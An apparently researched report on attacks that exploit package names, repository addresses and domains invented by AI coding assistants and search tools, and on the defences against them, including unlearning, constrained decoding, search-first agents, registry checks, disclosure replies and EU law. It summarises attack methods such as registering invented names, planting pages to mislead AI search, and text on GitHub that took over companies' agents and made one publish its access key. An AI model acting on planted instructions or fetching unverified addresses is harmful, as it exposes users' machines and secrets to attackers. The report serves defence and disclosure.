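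The team also put made-up package names into the requests, as a user might after picking up a false name from a web page. The share of invented names rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby it reached 81% to 95%. Retrieval and self-correction then did better than all the decoding methods, which makes sense because repeating a false name may well be the most likely continuation once it is in the prompt.

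A defence can also lower the rate of invented names by making the model recommend fewer packages. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined retrieval with self-correction on CodeLlama, and the share of invented names fell from 6.27% to 1.30%. But the model named only 231 packages, down from 1,004.

Djire and colleagues therefore also score how useful the recommendations are. For each task, they make a reference list of real packages whose descriptions suit it. Precision P is the share of the model's recommendations that are on the list, recall R is the share of the list that the model recommends, and the score is

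2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the list has five packages and the model recommends four, two of which are on the list. Then P is 0.5, R is 0.4 and the score is about 0.44. An answer that names no packages contains no invented ones but scores zero. The score is approximate, because a package can suit a task without having a similar description.

### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning was the most effective of the three defences, but it made both models worse at programming, to a degree few providers would accept in a coding product. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with automatic tests, DeepSeek Coder's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Liu and colleagues report a similar loss for DeepSeek Coder, from 72.6% to 45.7%, and a much larger one for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. They also found that the fine-tuned models often did not follow instructions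 about answer format.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive unlearning, a method meant to avoid this damage. Unlearning is further training that makes a model less likely to produce particular content. The developer usually knows in advance what to remove, such as one person's private data. Nobody has a complete list of the package names a model might invent, so adaptive unlearning has to find them as it goes.

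The software gives the model programming prompts, collects its answers and checks every package name in them. It then trains the model on those answers, making real package names more likely and invented ones less likely, while keeping the model's behaviour on the remaining tokens, such as code and punctuation, close to the original. When a prompt no longer yields anything new, the software replaces it with a related one, so that the model doesn't memorise corrections to a fixed set of questions.

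To suppress an invented name, the method divides the name's probability under the model in training by its probability under the original model. If this ratio is r, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

ln(1 + r^β)

where β controls the strength of the suppression. With β = 1, the penalty starts at 0.69, falls to about 0.1 when the name is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.01 when it is a hundredth as likely. After that there is little left to gain, so the training stops pushing. Some older unlearning methods have no such limit and can damage a model's other abilities until it produces gibberish.

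The method reduced the model's rate of invented packages by 88% on prompt variations it had not trained on, without reducing its performance on standard programming tests. If a current model's rate of about 4% fell by the same proportion, roughly one package mention in 200 would still name an invented package, and an attacker could survey the retrained model as easily as the old one.

Unlearning also requires a check of which package names are real, and an attacker can manipulate that check. If the software relies on the registry's current list, a name that an attacker has already registered counts as real, and the training makes the model more likely to recommend it. A provider could use a list from before the model's release, when nobody could yet have studied that model's answers. But attackers may have found the same name by querying an older model, and training with an old list would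 also make the model avoid genuine new packages. Reinforcing only packages with an established history would be safer.

### Allowing only names on a list

*PackMonitor* prevents a model from writing an unlisted package name in an install command, without changing the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues start from the observation that a registry's valid package names, unlike most facts, form a finite list that software can check exactly.

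A parser follows the text as the model writes it and acts only once the model begins an install command. At each step after that, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a name on the list and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. The model can end the name only when the characters so far spell a complete entry.

Suppose the list contained only numpy, numba and pandas, and the model had written "num". The software would allow "py" or "ba" and block everything else. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability of an allowed token is

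p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u in A. If the model originally gave 6% to "py", 2% to "ba" and 92% to tokens that led nowhere, the new probabilities would be 75% and 25%.

This example also shows that the chosen package, though real, may have nothing to do with the task. The model assigned a high probability to a name that doesn't exist, and the software limited the choice to two real packages that the model had rated unlikely.

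Liu and colleagues tested the defence on five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a list of 706,618 PyPI names. A larger model wrote requests designed to draw out invented packages. The defence reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero for all five models.

The defence increased the average time per answer by between 7% and 28%, less than retrieval or self-correction did for most models. Liu and colleagues give 0.3 seconds as the largest increase, but CodeLlama's time rose by 0.58 seconds in their timings. Some of that increase may be due to longer answers, since CodeLlama recommended about 50% more packages with the defence on. The software must first turn the whole list into a searchable structure, which takes 4.4 seconds for 700,000 names, but it can save the result and reload it in less than a tenth of a second.

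HumanEval scores did not change, which is better than the result for fine-tuning. This is to be expected, because the software intervenes only in install commands and HumanEval tasks require short pieces of code.

The result of zero applies only to the places the software monitors. The tested version covers Python install commands in chat answers. It does not cover the files that list a project's required packages or the set-up files for containers and automated builds, and agents often edit these files. Liu and colleagues did not test it in a complete coding agent.

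"Zero" also means only that every name was on the list. The provider has to update the list regularly, or the model can't recommend new packages. But if the updates come straight from the registry, they will include any packages attackers have registered. A curated list of trusted packages would keep most of those out, but it would also exclude new and obscure software. Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists a blunt and reactive defence that needs constant checking, though a company that uses a few hundred packages may find this manageable.

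### Searching before fetching

Lists are less practical for code repositories, because anyone can create a new one and many share a name. Spira and colleagues instead recommend that an agent search for a repository's project before fetching it. A change in one product shows how much this can help.

One comparison covered two versions of Cursor CLI, from January and April 2026. Both ran Gemini 3 Flash and received the same three requests for one recent project, with 20 runs per request.

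| Version and request | Searched first | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| January, all three requests | 5–15% | 65–75% |
| April, asked to fetch the project | 95% | 5.6% |
| April, asked to write the command | 40% | 60% |
| April, asked to print the command | 10% | 90% |

The January version never gave the right address. In the runs the table does not count as wrong, it gave no usable address. Since both versions used the same model, the improvement probably came from changes to the product around it.

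The 5.6% is one wrong address in 18 usable answers, so the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 27%. Even so, the difference from the last row is much too large to be chance. Cursor CLI had become safer for users who asked it to fetch the project but remained unsafe for users who asked for a command to run themselves.

In a larger set of tests, agents almost always gave the wrong address when they had not searched for it. Across 1,381 usable answers from Cursor CLI, covering three models and five projects, 93.4% of addresses were right when the agent had searched and 0.9% when it had not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs on the ten recent projects, and it gave the right address in all of those runs and none of the others. Google's Gemini CLI searched in 74 of 500 runs and gave the right address in 53 of them. It never gave the right address in the other 426 runs.

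A provider can therefore gain a lot by requiring the model to search instead of letting it decide whether to. Spira and colleagues suggest giving the model worked examples in which it searches first, checking requests for words such as "clone" or "install", and changing the fetching tool so that it won't run without a prior search. Changing the tool is the most dependable option, because the model can't skip a step that the software enforces. But it wouldn't protect a user who copies a printed command into a terminal, so the provider also has to require a search before the model writes an address as text.

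Searching can also fail. Gemini 3 Flash got the address of one project wrong in 55% of runs, even though it searched every time, because other projects shared the name. ClawHub's search sometimes left the genuine skill out of the first ten results. Outsiders can influence search results, as the attacks on AI search show. When a search returns several candidates, the agent still needs a way to choose between them, such as checking for a link from the project's official site.

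After Spira and colleagues reported their findings, Google said it had filed a bug with the team responsible, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards.

### Why checking that a name exists is not enough

An agent could refuse to install any package that isn't in the registry, but this would stop only the harmless cases, because a name that an attacker has registered passes the check.

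The check still saves the user from an error, and it can stop an agent from writing an unclaimed name into documentation or a skill, where other people and agents would find it later. The name Eriksen registered had spread this way, and a check when the skills were first written could have prevented it.

A careless check also blocks working code by rejecting modules that come with Python, such as json. These modules are not in the registry because every user already has them. Djire and colleagues calculate that counting them as invented can inflate a measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

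In everyday work, the check may seldom find anything. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* covers six models and 189 realistic Python tasks. Once the study allowed for packages whose import name differs from their registered name, none of the 1,134 answers imported a package that didn't exist. Churilov measured a rate of about 4% for one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 189 tasks may explain much of the difference, because they came from a benchmark that mostly calls for well-known libraries.

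The same six models did much worse on 100 further requests that asked for obscure or made-up libraries. Of those 600 answers, 244 (41%) imported something that didn't exist. A simple registry lookup detected all of them and raised no false alarms, but this result was guaranteed because the study defined an invented package as one missing from the registry. A package registered by an attacker would have counted as genuine under both the definition and the lookup.

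### What age, ownership and history add

A registry also records when a package appeared, how many versions it has had and often who wrote it. A package that an attacker has just registered under an invented name will usually have little history. The engineer in the Softjourn case recognised the suspicious package from this kind of information.

The Bayesian study automated the idea in its second check, which flags packages that are less than 180 days old and also have a single release, no named author or almost no description. The check raised ten flags that the registry lookup had not, all for two packages that most or all of the models had used when a request named them. Neither was in a public database of known malicious packages, so a scanner that relied on that database would have passed both.

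The study did not establish whether either package was harmful, and both may be ordinary new projects. The extra check lowered precision, the share of flags that were correct, from 95.6% to 91.5%. But the study counted every registered package as genuine, so even a flag for real malware would have lowered precision. The ten flags for these two packages show that the check can find packages the lookup can't, but not how often it would catch an attack.

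Such weak signals are more useful for prompting a review than for blocking a package. The study gives each flag a probability that the package is invented or hostile. A name missing from the registry gets 0.98. A recent package with no named author starts at 3/(3 + 7) = 0.30, which the researchers chose by judgement rather than from data. Each false alarm that a reviewer identifies adds one to the 7, so 20 false alarms and no real catches would reduce the probability to 3/30, or 0.10. An agent could refuse to install packages above a high threshold and ask for a review of those in the middle range.

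Raj and Sahu combined a registry lookup with a machine-learning tool that assesses ten features of a package. When the software flagged a package name, the model tried again at a higher temperature, and if that failed, a larger model took over. Of 300 prompts, 186 produced code with no flagged packages at the first attempt. Retries succeeded for another 28 and the larger model for 14, for a total of 228, or 76%. The other 72 prompts would have ended with a warning. Each retry requires another call to a model.

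Two of the ten features, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub project, provided 82% of the tool's signal. A one-line rule using only those two did as well as the machine-learning tool. Both scored nearly perfectly, but the test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented packages per model. An unregistered name has neither maintainers nor a link, so the scores may again partly reflect the registry lookup.

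The two features also have practical problems. PyPI generally doesn't show outsiders how many maintainers a package has, so the count is often zero for legitimate packages. Raj and Sahu warn that their tool would wrongly flag new legitimate packages, possibly for months. They did not test it against attackers who give a package convincing details.

Other signals have similar gaps. Download counts can mislead, since Lanyado's empty package collected thousands of downloads. Checking a package's age wouldn't have caught the old table-formatting program that Schipper found under an invented name. But requiring a minimum age forces an attacker to wait, which gives the registry and security companies more time to find the malware.

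A package name's history can reveal a danger that its current registry entry does not show. Some of the names that models suggested to Churilov had once hosted malware, and where npm has since put a placeholder under the name, a lookup would show that the package exists. A provider that kept a record of packages removed for malware could stop its models from recommending these names, or at least warn the user. This check probably takes the least work of those described here, because the registry has already identified the malware.

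### Choosing and showing sources in AI search

Like a package check, an AI search tool cannot establish that a source is trustworthy just by confirming that it exists. A page written to deceive loads normally, so the tool also has to assess whether its content is reliable.

Providers have the most influence over which pages the model reads and in what order. In Luo and Chen's tests, a single altered page had little effect unless it came first, and many first-place results were on sites where anyone with an account can post. A provider could rank such pages lower for questions about health, money or logins. But forums also contain honest reviews that companies don't control, so excluding them everywhere would make many answers worse.

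Requiring a second source helps only if the sources are independent. Tang and colleagues traced a promotional phrase about a road-bike brand to more than a hundred accounts. A tool that only counted pages would have treated the phrase as strongly corroborated. It would have to compare the wording, the accounts and the publication dates to detect that the pages probably had a common origin.

In a data void there may be no second source. The tool could then report that it found the claim in only one place, or decline to confirm it. Current products do this inconsistently. In the tests by Guerra and colleagues, most answers that used a planted page included no warning. Claude did not repeat Germain's false claim, although ChatGPT and Google did, but one question is not enough evidence to credit any particular safeguard.

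Visible citations let careful readers notice that a claim comes from the claimant's own website. The tools in Guerra's tests nearly always linked to the planted page when they used its content. But citations protect only readers who open them, and a link can make a weak claim look better supported than it is. Providers could also name the kind of source in the sentence itself, such as "according to the company's own site", which would inform readers who never click.

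Providers could also automatically test each link before showing it, which would catch the dead links that Rao's team found. As with packages, a working link may still be malicious, like those in Netcraft's tests of login questions. For logins, a provider could check the address against a list of the brand's official domains and withhold any it can't confirm. Checking the domain's age would help catch the sites that Unit 42 saw turn harmful within hours of registration, but not the fake bank site that had been online for almost a year.

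Filters for hidden instructions address another part of the problem but miss false statements in ordinary prose. The 2026 tests by Guerra's and Kong's teams did not include Bing or Copilot, so they don't measure how well the protections Microsoft began adding in 2024 work.

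## Who is responsible for the defence

Spira and colleagues reported their work on repositories and skills to eleven companies and projects before publishing it in July 2026, and ten had replied by then. Several replies came from bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Each programme's scope sets out the kinds of flaw it accepts.

| Recipient | Reply in 2026 | Answer | Reason |
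|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security risk | Anyone may create a repository under a free name, and the attack bypasses no GitHub control |
| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or other safeguards | Hallucination and prompt injection are risks in any use of language models |
| Cursor | 23 March | Not eligible for a bounty | The programme excludes asking the assistant to run untrusted instructions, including by downloading an untrusted repository |
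| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug | The product team will decide whether it needs a fix |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Out of scope | A model's answers count only if they have a verifiable security effect on a service in scope |
| OpenClaw | 6 May | Out of scope | A trusted user installed the skill, and the attack crosses no security boundary in OpenClaw's code |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Closed | The programme excludes hallucinations, and the products tested belong to others |
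| xAI | 7 May | Out of scope | Model problems belong with the safety team |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Accepted part of the problem | Its scans block malicious skills, but invented names are a real supply-chain risk |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Not a vulnerability | The harm stays inside the agent's container |

ZeroClaw had not replied, and the team still planned to contact others about Windsurf and Copilot. GitHub makes Copilot, but its reply dealt only with its hosting site.

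### Where the replies place the problem

Most of these reasons are sound on their own. GitHub exists to let people create repositories, and it can't tell from a name alone that a model invented it. Anthropic was right that the team had tested other companies' products, although Claude models also gave wrong addresses when the team queried them directly. NanoClaw's container limited the damage but didn't protect the data inside.

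The replies, however, leave nobody responsible for the wrong address. GitHub attributed the risk to models and agents, Anthropic pointed to other companies' products, and Cursor and OpenClaw treated the download as the user's decision. OpenClaw's own marketplace, ClawHub, disagreed with OpenClaw. Ten days after OpenClaw, which is itself an assistant, closed the report, ClawHub said that assistants needed to handle skill names more safely.

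The argument that users are responsible because they decide what to trust fits this attack badly. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, which concerns a different flaw, describes a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide what repositories and other content to bring in. But in the tests by Spira's team, the user asked for a real project and the assistant fetched a stranger's copy, so the user never decided to trust the stranger.

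When a company rules a security report out of scope, it decides only whether to pay for the report. The security company Mindgard found that a malicious program in a downloaded project could run when someone opened the project in Cursor on Windows. Cursor ruled the report out of scope and recommended a restricted mode, which organisations can enforce on all their machines. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* objects that this mode turns off the AI features people use Cursor for, and argues that bounty rules and customers' security are separate questions. In August 2026, Cursor changed the software so that the malicious program no longer ran.

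Companies have practical reasons to keep bounties narrow. According to CyberScoop, AI tools have greatly increased the number of reports that bounty programmes receive, including GitHub's. But narrow rules still cover some attacks on agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes attacks that used text on GitHub to take control of the companies' agents. One attack made Google's agent publish its own access key. A leaked key is easier to recognise as a breach than an invented address, which harms nobody until an outsider claims it.

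Two of the companies that declined the report, Anthropic and xAI, referred Spira and colleagues to their channels for reports about model behaviour. Anthropic had not answered through that channel by publication. The xAI safety team sent what looks like a standard message saying that it was processing such reports for evaluation. Spira and colleagues also informed security engineers at OpenAI, but they record no assessment from any of the three companies.

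### What changed afterwards

ClawHub said in May that it was considering reserving risky alternative names, checking new names that are close to existing ones, improving how alternative names lead to the genuine skill, and making assistants confirm a skill through search before installing it.

OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation now describes some related features. A skill's old name redirects to the new one after a rename, and software can search for an exact name. The marketplace identifies each skill by its publisher and name together, because two publishers can use the same name.

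The install command has changed too. OpenClaw's *Skills* gives a command that includes the publisher, while an earlier copy of the page gave only the skill's name. Neither copy has a date, and nothing published links the change to the report by Spira's team. The new command helps if the assistant looks up the publisher, but if the model supplies it from memory, it could make the same mistake it makes with the owners of GitHub projects.

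Cursor's command-line assistant also searched more often in its April version than in its January version, but Cursor has not said that the report prompted the change. Spira and colleagues do not say what happened to the bug that Google filed.

### The case for each party

A model provider can change the model's answers in every product that uses it, so its responsibility is fairly clear for predictable passwords, which it can largely fix. Its responsibility is less clear for invented names, which training can only reduce. The provider also can't detect every attempt to collect invented names, because someone surveying a hosted model may look like an ordinary researcher, and running an open model at home leaves the provider no record.

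The maker of an agent can see both the user's request and the address the agent is about to fetch, and it can stop the fetch. Requiring a search first would prevent most wrong addresses with only a little delay, and nobody would have to retrain a model or change a registry's rules. The maker therefore has the strongest duty to act first for agents that fetch or install things, but it can't do much for a person who copies a command from an ordinary chatbot.

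Platform operators can protect everyone at once, including people who copy commands by hand. But when somebody registers a name, the operator doesn't know that models invent that name unless it surveys the models or a researcher tells it. The work also costs money, and PyPI belongs to a non-profit organisation that earns nothing from AI companies' sales.

Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms such as GitHub could require every project name to be unique across the whole site. This would stop an outsider from giving a copy the name of an established project. But it would also disrupt ordinary work on GitHub, where developers routinely copy projects under their original names and many unrelated projects share simple names. The first person to take a name would own it, which could encourage more squatting. A warning when a new account copies a popular project would have fewer side effects.

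The user's organisation controls what its staff and their agents may install, and knows which machines hold valuable data. However, each organisation has to manage its own defence, and people working alone may have nobody to do it for them. Spira and colleagues doubt that human checks are a realistic solution, because people want agents to act with less supervision. That is a good reason not to rely on a person approving each command, but an organisation can also set limits that apply automatically.

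In AI search, websites and the company that runs the search tool share the work of defence. Websites can remove fake reviews or accounts, but the company chooses the sources and is best placed to spot a false claim that appears on many sites.

### What registries and marketplaces can block

When Churilov disclosed the original list of shared names, PyPI replied that its existing rules left 41 of them open to registration, but did not say which. The list contained 109 Python names by Churilov's first count and 121 by the corrected count, so the rules already blocked outsiders from registering roughly two thirds of them.

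These rules include the list of prohibited names and normalisation, which treats names as identical if they differ only in capitalisation or in their use of hyphens, underscores and dots. The two-thirds figure may overstate the effect of these rules, because a few of the disclosed names belonged to packages that already existed.

Skill marketplaces usually don't write down their normalisation rules, according to *skills registry threat models* (2026), so publishers and users can't know whether two similar spellings lead to the same skill. Writing the rules down would take little effort and would help assistants as well as people.

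A registry can also block a malicious package's name from being reused after removing the package. npm does this with placeholders, but Churilov does not say whether PyPI has blocked the names of the malicious packages it removed. Blocking a name after an attack has few side effects, since a legitimate developer would have little reason to want it.

ClawHub's staff can reserve, transfer, redirect or quarantine a disputed name, according to OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*. People can support a claim with evidence such as a project's official documentation or control of the same name on npm. The process suits a developer whose project someone has impersonated, but it is slower to help with an invented name, because the developer may not know that assistants use it.

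Publisher prefixes help only if the platform enforces them. OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub* says a plugin's prefix must match the publishing account. Yet OffSeq's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* describes unrelated accounts publishing 23 plugins under official-looking prefixes, because ClawHub had not properly reserved them. ClawHub tightened its reservations after the disclosure.

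ClawHub also relies on scans, which can stop a malicious release regardless of its name. But hiding suspicious skills in searches is optional, according to OpenClaw's documentation, so the maker of an assistant has to turn it on.

### Watching and reserving domains

A company can buy the domains that models invent for its brand and redirect visitors to its real site. It can also check new domain registrations against a watchlist of the invented names. Unit 42 used such a watchlist and detected the fake postal marketplace on the day somebody registered its domain. After detecting a fake site, the company can ask browser makers to block it or the domain seller to suspend its domain.

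A watchlist costs less than buying every domain and doesn't take names away from legitimate owners. Unit 42 removes a name from its list if the registration turns out to be harmless. But a watchlist works only if somebody reacts quickly, since harmful content can appear within hours. A registration can also come months after a model first produces the name, so a defender would have to keep watching throughout that time. In Churilov's study, 24 unpublished package names were later registered, a median of 89 days after 30 April (range 13 to 153 days).

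Buying the domains may be affordable for one large brand. Suppose each of the 250,000 unregistered domains that Unit 42 estimated for its 913 brands costs $10 a year. The total would be $2.5 million, but the average per brand would be

250,000 × $10 / 913 ≈ $2,740

a year. A bank could pay that easily. A credit union or small online shop might find it harder.

### Why nobody can reserve every name

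Those 250,000 domains are also only the ones that two models produced in response to one set of prompts. A new product name or a different model would add more. Another model would probably add many domains, because most of the invented package names in the 2024 study appeared in only one model's output.

The benefit of each reservation also falls quickly. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names accounted for 42% of the invented mentions, while the other 2,178 came up only about 1.7 times each. Blocking the remaining 58% of mentions would therefore take about 21 times as many reservations as blocking the shared names.

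The rarer names are still a risk. The invented name that somebody later registered with malware was not on the shared list, so a registry that blocked only the shared names would have missed it. Reserving the shared names therefore works best alongside checks on new registrations.

Reserving names also deprives future developers of useful ones, and somebody has to maintain the reservations and settle disputes. The registry should label placeholders clearly in its data so that agents don't mistake them for real packages.

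### Rules within organisations

Schipper found that a package can exist and still be the wrong one, so an installation rule should require staff to check that a package is the one their task needs, preferably through the project's official site.

An organisation can build much of the defence into its software. It can make computers install packages only from an internal collection and hold back very new releases until someone reviews them. This delays legitimate software, including urgent security fixes, so the organisation needs a fast way to approve exceptions. Agents should also work without access to passwords or customer data that their task doesn't require, which limits what an attacker can take if an agent still installs the wrong package.

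Staff can give the full address of a repository or skill, including the owner, so that the model doesn't have to supply it. This rule is easy to apply to internal instructions that people reuse. It works only if whoever writes the instruction has checked the address, because a mistake would send every reader and agent to the same wrong place.

Approving a skill once may not be enough. According to *skills registry threat models*, skills commonly update themselves when the assistant next starts. An update can request access to a new secret without new approval, because the user's earlier approval applied to the skill's name. The marketplace often has a hash of each file, a short code that changes when the file does, but many assistants never store it. An organisation should approve a specific version and turn off automatic updates where it can.

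### How researchers handle lists of invented names

A list of invented names is useful to both defenders and attackers. Keeping it private offers limited protection, since an attacker could repeat a survey like Churilov's for little money. But secrecy stops people who would use a ready-made list and wouldn't pay for a survey.

Researchers therefore often publish totals and withhold names. Unit 42 partly obscures the domains in its cases and provides them in full on request. It also shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies. Spira and colleagues redacted some technical details and are not releasing the harmful skill they tested. The invented names in Churilov's current paper all use npm prefixes that already belong to somebody, so an outsider could not register them.

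Earlier versions of Churilov's paper were less careful and printed 18 names from the shared list. Thirteen remain on the corrected list, and somebody has registered one of them. The package was empty, so the registration may have been a precaution or curiosity. One registration isn't enough to show that printing the names prompted it.

The accidental publication of the whole list shows more about handling than about attackers. Churilov discovered the mistake on 23 July 2026, nearly three months after it happened, and told Socket. Three days later, somebody made a separate copy of the repository. The list was removed from the current version of the repository in August, but it remained in the repository's history and in a public archive. Churilov did not remove the history or restrict the archive until 7 November, 107 days after the discovery, and told PyPI about the exposure that same day.

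Faster removal might have prevented the separate copy. PyPI could also have blocked the remaining names sooner if it had known they were public. Researchers could avoid much of this risk by storing names separately from code they intend to publish and by checking the code's whole history before release. If a list leaks, every operator that received it privately needs to know at once.

Reaching the right operator can be difficult. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that its support site sent them to an unsuitable bounty programme. Socket reviewed the npm names instead. As of the November paper, Churilov was still only planning to send each AI company the results for its own models. The companies able to retrain the models may therefore have been among the last to receive the names.

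### What the law requires

EU law contains several relevant duties, but none deals specifically with invented packages or domains. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate and secure, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. High-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure, but a general coding assistant or chatbot does not normally count as high-risk.

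The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside Article 15 whichever date applies. Even for a high-risk system, Article 15 does not clearly cover slopsquatting, because the attacker exploits an answer without altering it.

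Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. For the most capable models, these include assessing serious large-scale risks and protecting the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. An attacker who registers a name the model invented doesn't break into the model or its infrastructure. A provider might still have to consider the risk if it became large enough, but the Act sets no limit on how often a model may invent names.

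The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, which can include a coding assistant that people install. It generally doesn't cover a service that runs only on a website. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products with suitable security and take care when using other people's components, including free ones. A company that ships a malicious package in its product couldn't excuse itself merely by saying that an AI had recommended the package.

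Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It is untested whether this covers an assistant's tendency to fetch invented addresses. A company's bounty rules don't settle this, so the company might have to report a flaw even if it pays no reward for it.

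Platform operators have narrower duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting software in an open registry does not by itself make the operator its seller. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, but it rules out a general duty to monitor what users upload. An operator therefore has to deal with reports of malware, but neither law clearly requires it to find out which package names models invent and block them in advance.

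Victims may soon have a stronger claim against software makers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can remain liable for a defect even if a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm. A court would still have to decide whether inventing an address made the assistant defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data files, but not purely financial loss, so it would not normally compensate someone who sent money to a fake bank site.
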